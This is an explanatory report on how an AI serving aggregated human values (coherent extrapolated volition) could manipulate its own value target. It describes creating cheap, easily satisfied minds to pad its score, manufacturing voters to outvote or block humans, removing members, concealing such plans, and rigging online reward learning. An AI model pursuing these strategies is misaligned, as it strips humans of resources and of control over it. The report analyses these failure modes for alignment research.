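# An AI system creating new minds to change the values it is meant to serve

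## The value target and the minds counted in it

An AI system that serves the combined wishes of a group can change those wishes by changing who belongs to the group. Suppose engineers build a very powerful system and tell it to satisfy everyone's idealized values, meaning what each person would want after learning more and thinking longer. The system can create minds, and a new mind counts as part of "everyone" as soon as it exists. It makes eight trillion minds whose only wish is for a certain lamp to stay lit, and it keeps the lamp lit. If every mind counts equally, the world's eight billion humans hold about 0.1% of the total weight. The system can neglect them almost entirely and still score close to perfectly on its assigned task.

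No such system exists, and few authors have written about this exact case. The ideas behind it come from an older discussion of what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, ought to do. A system's value target is whatever its builders made it to serve, here the combined idealized values of a group. The original members are the minds that belong to the group before the system acts. Created minds are those the system makes, whether they run on computers or in living bodies.

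### Idealized values instead of orders

Orders are the simplest way to direct a powerful machine, but a person can order something that won't get them what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B but hands him box A has obeyed him without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. Fred would only miss out on a diamond, but a machine that can remake the world might kill someone by granting their badly informed wish.

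Yudkowsky thinks fixed principles do no better. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a system given only ten of them would be indifferent to the rest, so it might keep people safe but take away their liberty. Lists of principles also go out of date. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on the Arbital wiki, he imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own values and getting a future full of glorious deaths in battle. People today can't be sure their descendants will judge them more kindly. Programmers who write in their own morality also give themselves more say over the future than anyone else, which Yudkowsky thinks they have done nothing to deserve.

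His alternative, coherent extrapolated volition or CEV, has the system work out what people would want under better conditions and act on that. On Arbital he describes three directions in which to extrapolate a mind:

- More knowledge. A friend asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade, and would ask for lemonade if he could see inside.
- More arguments considered. Someone set on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization.
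- More self-knowledge, and with it some self-control. A campaigner against green shoes believes that he acts out of goodness, and would change his mind if he could see how much bitterness he feels towards the people who wear them.

The 2004 paper adds that people should develop their views in one another's company, since a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would become somebody else. The system would build a model of each mind and estimate how its preferences would shift, without operating on anyone's brain.

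The system would then act only where the extrapolated volitions agree. Nearly all humans would presumably want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so the system should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people might never agree on them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, settled preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent, and that the system should need less consensus to prevent something than to steer people into one narrow future. In the same paper, he doubted whether the detailed rules about influence belonged in the starting design. On Arbital he also calls the whole scheme far too hard for anybody's first attempt at a smarter-than-human AI, so CEV is best read as a goal for projects that can already reliably direct an AI towards a chosen target.

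### Who counts, how to find out what they want, and how to combine it

Extrapolating volitions and looking for agreement both presuppose a list of minds. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) points out that every proposal of this kind involves three choices, which it calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is the choice of whose values to include. Measurement is the choice of how to identify those values, which CEV does by extrapolation. Aggregation is the choice of how to combine them into a single set.

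In CEV, the extrapolation base is the set of minds whose extrapolated volitions go into the target. A membership rule determines which minds belong to the base, and as of what time. An aggregation rule combines the members' volitions, for instance by a sum, an average or a vote.

Baum's main claim is that designers cannot hand these choices to the AI. Even a vote on who may vote needs an existing electorate. In the United States, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Different choices yield different "views of society", and there is no single view for the AI to discover. Baum illustrates standing with self-driving cars. A car that learns its driving style from its passengers will tend to go fast, while one that also gives weight to everyone affected by pollution will go slower. One study he cites found that programming alone could change such a car's energy efficiency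 per mile by 13 per cent.

CEV can revise whose values it counts, but the group it starts with still shapes all the later ones, as Baum says about electorates. Yudkowsky would start with the humans who exist today and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round, so only humans would take part in that decision.

The membership rule must also specify as of when minds are counted, which is easy to overlook. Baum illustrates this with future generations. People tend to value future events and people less than present ones, and future people could vastly outnumber the living. If only the living have standing, he argues, an AI might let them use up resources and pollute the planet at their successors' expense. This is a serious moral reason to include people who do not exist yet. But a base that includes them has no fixed size, and anything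 that influences who gets born or built also influences the base.

### Yudkowsky's base: the humans alive now

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends a base of currently existing humans largely by rejecting alternatives, such as adding other mammals. He argues that if humans ought to give animals a say, humans who knew more and had thought longer would decide to do so, and the system would act on that decision. If they ought not to, including animals in the base would risk making a mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want alarming things. He imagines them outvoting humanity and choosing a world in which they become god-emperors over other, suffering animals.

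He sees that both arguments prove too much, because the system's builders could also use them to justify extrapolating only themselves and trusting their own wiser selves to be generous to the rest of humanity. The argument against doing so is about fairness among people who are in a position to quarrel. Some people care about animals and some do not, and the programmers have no special reason to install either view in advance. Those who want animals protected can use part of their own share of influence to protect them. Animals do not sponsor the project or get angry at people who try to take over the world. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an option on which people can converge without bargaining because it stands out.

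The same reasoning excludes intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, whose volitions may be as alien as a parasitic wasp's and who are not here to protest. The dead are also excluded, though more reluctantly. The living can still include someone who has died if, on reflection, they would want to.

Yudkowsky includes small children and uncontacted tribes, although they cannot sponsor or block anything either. He says that ignoring powerless living people seems more like being a jerk than ignoring powerless dead ones, that their relatives might take offence, and that they will be present in the future the system shapes. The last reason would also support including a created mind, which would be present in that future too, but Yudkowsky's political argument excludes it because nobody can protest before existing.

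A commenter on the same page doubted that counting only living people is much of a Schelling point. A rich person might propose to weight people by their present influence, a traditionalist to count every human who has ever lived, and a parent of many children to count the people who would have existed in future generations. Each proposal would find supporters. A list of living people is the easiest of these to check, though not necessarily fair.

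Yudkowsky also describes how a closed base could harm those outside it. In his example, perhaps 90 per cent of humans, even after the best extrapolation, would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves and it was acceptable to create artificial people and hurt them. His suggested safeguard is to extrapolate the people who contributed to the project and use the result to approve or reject humanity's CEV as a whole. After a rejection, the system would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would disregard everybody else if given unchecked power. The artificial people have no say at any stage of this process, because only humans make the judgment.

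### Moret's base: every sentient being, present and future

Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), thinks this dependence on human goodwill is reason enough to change the base. His Sentientist CEV would aim at what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want after thinking much longer under better conditions. A sentient being is one that can have good or bad experiences. The base therefore includes animals and any digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and might have experiences and interests.

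Moret compares a CEV that extrapolates only humans to one that extrapolates only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI, or only men. On reflection, the chief executive or the men might turn out to care about everyone equally. Few people would accept that gamble, because everybody left out would count only as far as those included happened to care about them. A CEV for humans alone puts animals and digital minds in that position, and Moret thinks the odds are worse for them. People care most about those who are close and similar to them, and factory farming is some evidence of how they treat others.

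Moret's weightiest reason is the amount of suffering at stake. A civilization guided by human volitions might spread wild animals to other planets, run detailed simulations full of suffering creatures, or fill its software with subprograms that can feel pain. This could create more suffering than Earth has ever contained. Moret thinks the chance is too large to ignore, though he does not claim it is likely. If the victims' volitions were added to the base once they existed, the target would include enormous opposition to their suffering. For the same reason, he would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

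Moret answers Yudkowsky's appeal to fairness by arguing that animals and infants are equally powerless, so powerlessness cannot justify treating them differently. He adds that if keeping some beings out of the base matters, membership must affect what the AI does, so nobody can also claim that the excluded beings would do just as well outside it. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that people who care about animals would have to use some of their influence on the animals' behalf. They disagree mainly about who should bear the risk that even an idealized humanity would not care enough about the excluded beings.

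Moret says that other reasons could outweigh his. A slightly botched version of his proposal might create huge numbers of digital minds whose suffering goes unnoticed. Trying to impose it on people who strongly want only humans to be counted might provoke a backlash that leaves animals and digital minds worse off than before.

### Minds that someone can manufacture

If animals and human descendants were the only candidates, an open base would raise hard questions of fairness but would be difficult to rig. A human population takes decades to grow. Parents who want another vote for their views must wait about twenty years for a child to reach voting age, and the child may disagree with them.

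Digital minds remove both obstacles. Moret notes that, relative to the resources needed for upkeep, copying a digital mind would plausibly take far fewer resources than human reproduction does. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make the broader point that biological creatures are a small part of the range of possible minds, and that many moral intuitions and practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for other minds. They raise the prospect of mass-produced digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. "One person, one vote" is one such practice, because it assumes that new voters take a lot of time and resources to create.

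A manufacturer could choose what such a mind wants as well as how many copies to run. But CEV counts the mind's extrapolated volition, which is what it would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. A mind built to want a lit lamp might then want companionship or a share of the galaxy. To exploit the rule, the manufacturer would need minds whose wants stay simple however far the system extrapolates them.

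It is still unknown whether a computer can have experiences, and a strict rule about which minds count could exclude digital minds until that question is settled. Excluding uploads, which are working copies of particular human brains, would be harder to justify. If an upload thinks and remembers as its original does, there is no obvious reason to exclude it under a rule that counts "all humans".

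### From Dr. Evil to the system itself

The first well-known version of the problem centres on an upload of this kind. Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a very short story on the forum LessWrong, is set in 2045. The Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's paper, will start CEV in a week. Its rival Dr. Evil has learned to scan and emulate brains, but his emulations run too slowly for him to catch up. Then he realizes that he can let the Institute win. CEV is supposed to weight all of humanity equally, and he reasons that uploads are surely human. If he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, the rest of humanity will have less than 1 per cent of the weight.

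He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, so he uses compression, which lets a trillion identical copies take up little more room than one. In case CEV treats identical copies as a single individual, he gives each one a unique experience before archiving the copy. The copies still share almost all their information, so they just fit, and they need to exist only on the day of the count.

The comments below the story describe ways this could happen without a villain. One reader observed that once emulation hardware is cheap, emulations with unrepresentative values could rapidly become the majority. Another imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into trillions of branches to work on a problem. If the minds are counted partway through his calculation, it is unclear whether each branch gets a vote.

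The blogger Scott Alexander tried to save the scheme by suggesting that the AI could commit itself to deleting the copies of anyone who had cloned himself a trillion times, which would deter people from trying and so increase utility. Wei Dai asked whose utility he meant. If Dr. Evil already holds 99 per cent of the weight in a target that includes his copies, the AI has no reason to delete them. Alexander agreed that his idea failed, because the AI would stop later imitators but leave Dr. Evil in charge. The exchange shows that an AI cannot use an altered target to correct the alteration.

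*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) groups such schemes together as manipulation, which it defines as any action that changes society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. In its main example, someone kills everyone who holds rival ethical views, and an AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive then adopts the killer's values. A summary of the paper from GCRI, Baum's own institute, mentions fertility policy alongside genocide, and fertility policy can work by adding people. Baum describes the problem as previously overlooked, which may be true of the academic literature, but Wei Dai had described a clear instance of it fourteen years earlier.

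In the story, and in Baum's example of the killer, somebody outside the AI manipulates the value target. Moret noticed in 2023 that the AI itself could manipulate the target it serves. Under one way of counting future beings, it could create many digital minds that are easy to satisfy.

Dr. Evil has a week, limited storage and a single chance before the count, while the system would act after it starts, with all the resources it controls and exact knowledge of the rule. Dr. Evil also copies a mind with ambitions that the AI must then work to fulfil. A system that only needed a high score would choose whichever minds were easiest to satisfy.

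A precaution that works against Dr. Evil may not work against a system that creates new minds, and vice versa. A reader of Wei Dai's story proposed running CEV in secret and telling the public afterwards. That might defeat Dr. Evil, but it would not stop the system from adding minds later. Counting only the minds that exist on launch day would prevent new minds from changing the target, but it would still include the trillion copies of Dr. Evil that already exist.

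## How creating minds changes the target

Moret came across the problem while working out how an AI should treat beings that do not exist yet. He considers a rule somewhat simpler than the one he favours. Under this rule, the AI should take whichever action is expected to best fulfil the coherent extrapolated volition of all the beings that would exist after that action.

Moret thinks the rule would probably lead to disaster. A system that follows it could create many digital minds whose extrapolated volitions are very simple to satisfy. With enough of them, their volitions could outweigh those of all existing humans and animals by many orders of magnitude. The system might then disregard the humans and animals and do only what pleases the new minds. What those minds want might not seem valuable to us, even after much longer reflection. Moret calls this reward hacking, which means getting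 a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

Moret traces the fault to the control that the rule gives the system over who comes into existence, whatever the existing members would prefer. The system looks for the action that best satisfies the minds that would exist after that action, so its choice affects both how well the members fare and who they are. If the population were fixed, the system could raise its score only by serving somebody better, but under this rule it can also choose whom it has to serve. Moret's own proposal judges each action by the volitions of the beings that exist when the system decides, and counts new beings' volitions only once those beings exist.

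### A worked example

Moret makes the argument without numbers, so the ones below are invented for illustration. Suppose there are 8 billion original members and 8 billion units of resources. Each original's satisfaction rises in a straight line from 0 with no resources to 1 with 2 units. An equal division gives each original 1 unit and a satisfaction of 0.50. The system can also create a new mind and satisfy it completely using a total of 0.001 units. All minds count equally.

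| Resources spent on new minds | New minds | Satisfaction of each original | Average satisfaction | Sum of satisfaction | New minds' share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% | 8 billion | 0.4995 | 0.75 | 12 billion | 50% |
| 10% | 800 billion | 0.45 | 0.995 | 804 billion | 99% |
| 100% | 8 trillion | 0 | 0.999 | 8 trillion | 99.9% |

The last row includes the eight trillion minds that want only a lit lamp. The average has almost doubled, even though the originals have lost everything.

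Most of the rise in the average comes early. Moving one thousandth of the resources to new minds raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, and moving a tenth raises it to 0.995. The remaining nine tenths add only about 0.004. A system that stopped at 0.99 would leave the originals nearly as well off as before, but one that maximizes the average would take everything from them to gain the last 0.004. If the system maximizes a sum instead, each unit of resources moved to new minds adds as much as the one before.

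### When creating minds pays

In the example, let k be the resources needed to satisfy an original completely, and c the resources needed to make a new mind and satisfy it completely. The resources for each new mind are taken from the originals' share, which reduces their combined satisfaction by c/k. With c at 0.001 and k at 2, the originals lose 0.0005 in total, while the new mind contributes 1.

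If the score is a sum, each new mind changes it by 1 − c/k. Creating a mind therefore raises the score whenever c is less than k, meaning that making and satisfying a new mind takes fewer resources than satisfying an original one.

An average sets a stricter condition. If the base has n members and an average satisfaction of A, the total is nA. Adding one mind makes the new average

(nA + 1 − c/k) / (n + 1),

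which is higher than A exactly when 1 − c/k is higher than A. In the example, 0.9995 is well above 0.50. Each further mind pulls the average closer to 0.9995 without ever reaching it. If the first new mind pays, therefore, so does every later one until the resources run out.

If the number of units a new mind needs falls between these two limits, creating it raises the sum but not the average. A new mind that needed 1.5 units would raise the sum, because 1.5 is less than 2, but it would lower the average, because it would add only 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to the sum. A new mind that needed as many units as an original would raise neither.

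Abundance also matters. With 16 billion units, the system could satisfy every original completely. The average would then be 1 and no new mind could raise it, though a summing system would still gain by diverting resources to minds that need fewer of them. But it may be impossible to satisfy everyone completely, however many resources there are. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the pleasure people take in relative status, or in power over others, is inherently scarce, since one person can gain status or power only if another loses it. If extrapolated humans kept some of these wants, their average would stay below 1 even in the richest possible world, and adding minds that need few enough resources to satisfy would still raise it.

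### How cheap a mind could be

A ratio of 2,000 to 1 between k and c is plausible because some wants take no resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, which they already do, and a preference that somebody press a particular red button at least once. Minds can also share a want, so that a single lamp satisfies eight trillion of them. In such cases, c is little more than what it takes to build and run the smallest mind that the membership rule admits.

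Giving every agent an equal say makes small minds especially attractive to an AI that creates minds to change its target. Shulman and Bostrom mention as a drawback that such methods may give a minimal system, such as a digital thermostat, the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. A rule that excludes thermostats still has this problem, because whichever qualifying minds take the fewest resources to create will count as much as any other.

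A stricter rule would raise c. Moret holds that every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones, so a sentient lamp-lover would want pleasant experiences as well as the lamp. Providing them need not raise c much. Human pleasures fade with repetition because of boredom and tolerance, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could weaken both in a digital mind. Some philosophers exclude "unreasonable" preferences, such as an obsession with counting every blade of grass on Princeton's lawns. A system could satisfy that rule too by creating minds that want love, knowledge and achievement, and giving them close equivalents in virtual reality.

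In discussing how to divide scarce resources, the same authors imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That ratio is 120 to 1, far less extreme than 2,000 to 1. If full satisfaction required resources in the same proportion, all the resources in the example could fully satisfy 480 billion new minds. Average satisfaction would then be about 0.98, with the originals still getting nothing.

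### What the example takes for granted

Each extra unit of resources probably adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before. Food and shelter do more for a person than a second house, so the system takes an original's least important units first. This slows the transfer but does not prevent it. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the square root of spending, and that 2 units still satisfy an original completely. A summing system would keep moving resources until a further unit did as much for an original as for new minds. Since a unit spent on new minds yields a thousand satisfied members, the transfer would stop only when each original's satisfaction had fallen to 0.00025, where 1 is complete satisfaction.

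The floor at 0 matters more because it limits how much objections can count. The original members would presumably hate to see their world converted into housing for lamp-lovers, and their volitions would count against the plan, but on a scale from 0 to 1 their scores can only drop from 0.50 to 0. If the scale allowed negative values, objections could count for more, but they would have to be very strong to outweigh the new minds' satisfaction. With a tenth of the resources spent, each original member's score would have to fall to about −50 before the average dropped below its starting point, and to about −100 before the sum did. Objections could have that much influence only if the aggregation rule let one mind's misery cancel the contentment of fifty or a hundred others.

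Doubt about whether the new minds would count is also weak protection, because the rule works with expected results. Suppose the system is unsure whether the things it builds would have volitions. Under a sum, staking every resource on them raises the expected result if the chance of success is better than c/k, which is 1 in 2,000. Under an average, spending one per cent of the resources raises it if the chance is better than about 1.1 per cent. A membership rule as inclusive as Moret's might admit them despite this doubt.

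### Padding the score, outvoting the originals and blocking agreement

In the example, humans go without because the system spends the resources elsewhere, not because the new minds want them to. This is padding, which means raising the score by adding members who are already satisfied. It requires an aggregation rule that adds up or averages satisfaction, and it harms the original members only to the extent that it uses resources they would have had.

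New minds can also change which options the group prefers. Suppose the aggregation rule chooses between two plans by counting supporters. If m new minds join N originals, they make up a share p = m/(N + m) of the base, so reaching a given share takes m = pN/(1 − p) new minds. The following numbers assume 8 billion originals and new minds at 0.001 unit each.

| Share of the base held by new minds | New minds needed | Share of all resources used |
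|---|---|---|
| 10% | 889 million | 0.01% |
| 50% | 8 billion | 0.1% |
| 80% | 32 billion | 0.4% |
| 90% | 72 billion | 0.9% |
| 99% | 792 billion | 9.9% |
| 99.9% | about 8 trillion | 99.9% |

Outvoting the original minds therefore takes far fewer resources than inflating the score as far as possible. A thousandth of the resources is enough to give the new minds half the votes, and one more mind gives them a majority. They can then use the originals' remaining resources however they prefer. Shulman and Bostrom foresee something similar in ordinary politics, where democratic principles would entitle an enormous digital supermajority to control transfer payments and the system of property rights.

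Such a bloc could also make its position permanent. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He called this a real possibility and saw no way to rule it out in advance without taking over the decision himself. He had existing people in mind, but 32 billion created minds would make up the same 80 per cent share. If members of the base could revise its membership rule, the created minds could vote to remove the original humans.

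Moret's passage covers both padding and outvoting. His phrase "reward hacking" concerns the score, while the overwhelming "force" of the new volitions concerns who steers the system. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a related distinction. It objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two ways for digital minds to outweigh humans, either by each getting more well-being out of the same resources or by being more numerous. In the example, this efficiency in turning resources into well-being determines whether padding is worthwhile, because it sets c. It gives a single mind no extra influence in a vote with equal weights, because an extremely contented member has the same tiny share as everyone else.

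If votes were weighted by strength of desire, one mind with an enormous desire might by itself outvote humanity. Shulman and Bostrom regard such a mind as harder to make sense of than one whose desires are easy to satisfy. In the standard theory, the strength of a preference is defined only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so comparing two minds requires a further assumption. The methods that give every agent an equal say mostly remove the advantage of having superhumanly strong desires, but a system can still get around them by creating more agents.

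Some aggregation rules, such as CEV's, require broad agreement before the system acts. Under such a rule, a much smaller number of new minds can block everyone else. Suppose a plan needs 90 per cent support and all N originals support it. Adding m dissenters reduces support to N/(N + m), which is less than 90 per cent once m exceeds one ninth of N, or about 889 million minds if N is 8 billion. If only 92 per cent of the originals supported the plan, about 178 million dissenters would be enough.

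A headcount may even understate these dissenters' influence. In Yudkowsky's account, a volition counts for less if it contradicts itself ("muddle") or if nobody can predict where it will end up ("spread"). Humans have plenty of both, but a mind made to hold one simple wish would have almost neither. In Yudkowsky's example, a firm 10 per cent counters a muddled 60 per cent, which implies that each firm person has at least six times the weight of a muddled one. At that ratio, about 150 million single-minded dissenters could have as much influence as 889 million muddled ones. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing things to require less consensus, which helps anybody who can manufacture opponents.

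The effect of blocking agreement depends on what the system does without it. In the 2004 design, a young AI that finds humanity's volition too chaotic leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. Dissenters would then produce a stalemate or stop the project. But Yudkowsky also relied on agreement to end the system's role. If humanity's extrapolated volitions opposed the system continuing to act for them, it would replace itself or shut down in an orderly way. Minds that opposed ending its role could prevent that agreement.

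A system can even raise its score by creating minds that block a wish. Suppose its score is the proportion of the group's agreed wishes that it has carried out. If all humans want an end to ageing, the system has a very hard task. By adding enough minds that oppose the idea, it could remove the wish from the list and would no longer have to fulfil it.

### Removing members who are hard to satisfy

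A base can also shrink. In the example, suppose the system makes no new minds, painlessly kills half of the originals and divides the resources among the rest. Each survivor has 2 units and is completely satisfied. The average rises from 0.50 to 1, higher than adding 8 trillion new minds could raise it. The sum stays at 4 billion, because half as many people are each twice as satisfied.

The arithmetic leaves out the survivors' grief and fear, which would lower their satisfaction. It also leaves out the wishes of the dead, including their wish to go on living, but the rule requires this because it counts only the minds that exist after the action.

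A system can also combine removing members with creating them. After it has used all its resources to create new minds, the originals still keep the average at 0.999 instead of 1, so an averaging system would have a small but definite reason to remove them. A summing system would have no reason to remove people who contribute nothing and use nothing, but would gain by removing anyone whose body or land it could turn into housing for minds that need fewer resources.

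To defeat Dr. Evil's copies, a reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* proposed having an AI learn from existing humans what a human mind is, and then extrapolate every possible human mind instead of the actual ones. Making extra copies would then gain Dr. Evil nothing. But someone could still alter the sample the AI learned from by first wiping out part of humanity, and the reader conceded that the proposal "leaves a window open to gaming by genocide".

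### A system that wants a high score and a system with aims of its own

The system in Moret's passage pursues only its score, and it makes minds that are easy to please. A system could also create minds to win permission. Suppose a flaw in training has given an AI the unintended aim of covering the Moon with telescopes. Its builders have designed it so that it can carry out a large plan only if at least 90 per cent of the base approves.

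Lamp-loving minds would be useless to this system because they are indifferent to telescopes, and under a rule that requires members to be in favour, each would count as a member who is not. The system needs minds that want telescopes on the Moon and would still want them after learning more and thinking longer. If every human objects, 72 billion such minds would be enough, and creating them would use less than one per cent of the resources in the example. Even if each mind took 0.05 unit, fifty times the earlier figure for a lamp-loving mind, 8 billion of them would use only 5 per cent of the resources and give the system half of the votes.

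The score-seeking system needs fairly few abilities. It must be able to make minds that the membership rule admits, predict what they will want after extrapolation, and satisfy them with fewer resources than it would need to satisfy the originals. It has no hidden purpose, and its plan does not depend on deceiving anybody, though it might conceal the plan if people could switch it off before the new minds existed. The new minds raise the score that its builders told it to raise, so the system becomes more likely to find this solution as it gets better at its assigned task.

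More has to go wrong before the telescope-builder becomes dangerous. Its private aim must survive whatever tests its builders run. It must be able to create voters but unable to get around the approval rule, since otherwise it would have no reason to bother with votes. The minds it creates must still approve after extrapolation, which includes learning why they exist. A mind that learned it had been built to vote for telescopes might resent this and change its view, so the system would have to design minds that would not. It would also have to add them to the base before its original members could agree to stop it, which gives it a motive for secrecy that the score-seeker may lack.

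People might one day use similar methods to protect themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans in a world where digital minds outnumber them could create a supermajority of contented digital minds motivated to uphold human rights and property. A telescope-builder would use the same technique to take control away from humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineering a mind's preferences precisely enough to guarantee its consent may be objectionable, and they compare this with the unease many people would feel about genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions.

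Unlike the builders of the telescope system, the builders of the score-seeker could not say that it had acquired the wrong aim. In Yudkowsky's example of a wrong aim, an AI trained to make humans smile ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A smiley face is not a smiling human, so that AI has learned something other than what its trainers had in mind. The lamp-loving minds, however, are members of the base under the rule as written, and the score-seeker gives them what they want, so in Yudkowsky's phrase it "works as designed, but not as planned".

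The system's designers presumably wrote "all the beings that would exist" so that it would not neglect people not yet born. They assumed the system would have to take the future population as given, but their rule lets the system choose that population. Under some moral theories, a universe full of satisfied lamp-lovers would be good. But if the designers meant to help the 8 billion people who already existed, they have failed, even though the average is 0.999.

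## When a system can steer the goal it is learning

Any machine that must learn its goal while acting faces a more general form of the problem with a base that the system can enlarge. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when such a machine can push its own learning towards a convenient goal. They do not discuss populations, and Moret does not use their mathematics, so the link between the two is this report's inference.

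Engineers who write a machine's scoring rule by hand often have to patch it after the machine finds an easy trick that scores well. If the machine learns the rule from people instead, those people can correct it along the way. But a machine that tries to maximize its score while still learning the rule has a reason to influence what people tell it, because their answers affect its score.

### Judging a plan by the goal it leads to

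A machine that is still learning its goal needs some way to compare plans. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that it should judge each plan by the goal it would hold after carrying the plan out. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, explains the reason with a drone that has a sandwich to deliver and does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. The drone gains nothing by finding out if it judges plans by its present goal, which values both destinations equally, but finding out is worth a small loss if it judges them by the goal it will have once it knows.

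Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives a numerical example of the mistake that Dewey's proposal should prevent. A machine is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 1.5 at half weight. If it asks, it will do whichever it learns is right. By its present values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, an average of 1. This is less than the 1.5 it gets without asking, so it prefers not to ask. By the values it will hold after the answer, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 3, an average of 2, so it asks. Armstrong remarks in a footnote that Dewey's paper mixes the right formula with the faulty one.

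Using future values removes this problem but leaves another. Suppose the machine has predicted that the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths at half weight, worth 1.5. Under its rule, its values change only when it actually receives the answer, so it doesn't ask and causes the deaths. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would scheme to get the question answered. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

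### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

The 2020 paper turns these puzzles into general definitions. A machine acts and observes for n rounds, and the full record of its actions and observations is a complete history, written hₙ. A reward function, R, assigns a number to every complete history, so each reward function is one candidate goal. A reward-function learning process, ρ, is a rule that takes a complete history and gives each candidate goal a probability:

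P(R | hₙ, ρ).

The definition is deliberately broad. It covers both a machine that asks its programmer what to do and one that chooses its own goal, writes it down, and then adopts it.

The machine scores a history by averaging the candidate goals' rewards, weighted by these probabilities:

Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) R(hₙ), summed over the candidate goals R.

The machine then picks the policy with the highest expected score. A policy, π, specifies what to do after every partial history. An environment, μ, specifies how the world responds to each action, and the prior, ξ, gives the machine's initial probability for each environment.

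A learning process is riggable if the machine's choice of actions can change what it should expect to learn. It is unriggable if no choice of actions can do so. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, uses a coin to explain the difference. Someone has tossed a coin out of the machine's sight, and the machine must adopt one goal if it shows heads and another if it shows tails. If the machine looks, it will become certain of one goal, with equal chances of either. If it does not look, it will stay evenly divided. On average the result is the same. If the machine can turn the coin over by hand, it can decide the result. In symbols, a process is unriggable when

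Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) e(hₙ), summed over the complete histories hₙ,

has the same value for every policy π, starting from any partial history hₘ. Here e(hₙ) = Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) R is the mixture of goals that the machine holds at the end of history hₙ. Ordinary beliefs obey a similar law. Someone who expects to be more confident of something tomorrow should already be more confident of it today.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts that the machine cannot change. There must then be a rule, η, that gives the probability of each goal being right in each environment, and the learning process must follow from that rule:

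P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | hₙ, ξ), summed over the environments μ.

The machine infers from its history which environment it is probably in, and η converts that inference into probabilities for the goals. Its actions can affect how much it learns about the environment, but not which goal is right in that environment.

A careful inquiry can fail these tests where a careless one passes. The same post describes two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, and a machine that wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. A machine that immediately asks a random guard and believes the answer is a proper learner, because the answer depends on facts outside its control, though it may learn the wrong thing. A machine that first works out which guard is truthful, and commits to that guard's answer only once it is sure, is not a proper learner. If it foresees an inconvenient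 answer, it can stop inquiring just short of certainty, or take control of the truthful guard and force him to say something else.

### One child, three sets of beliefs

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 for medicine. The child always follows the same rule, but how the rule is classified depends on what the child believes about the parents.

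| The child's beliefs about the parents | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
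| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either one. If they are certain to disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career, and the child expects a reward of 10 from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father.

In the middle case, the process is influenceable. If it were uninfluenceable, there would have to be a single right career in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking. Because the child may be living in that world, the right career there would have to be banking. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine, so the right career there would have to be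 medicine, which contradicts the first result.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If facts about the environment determine the goal, what the machine should expect to learn depends only on its current beliefs about those facts, and no policy can shift those beliefs on average. The converse is only partly true. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same average goals and the same predictions about what the machine will observe.

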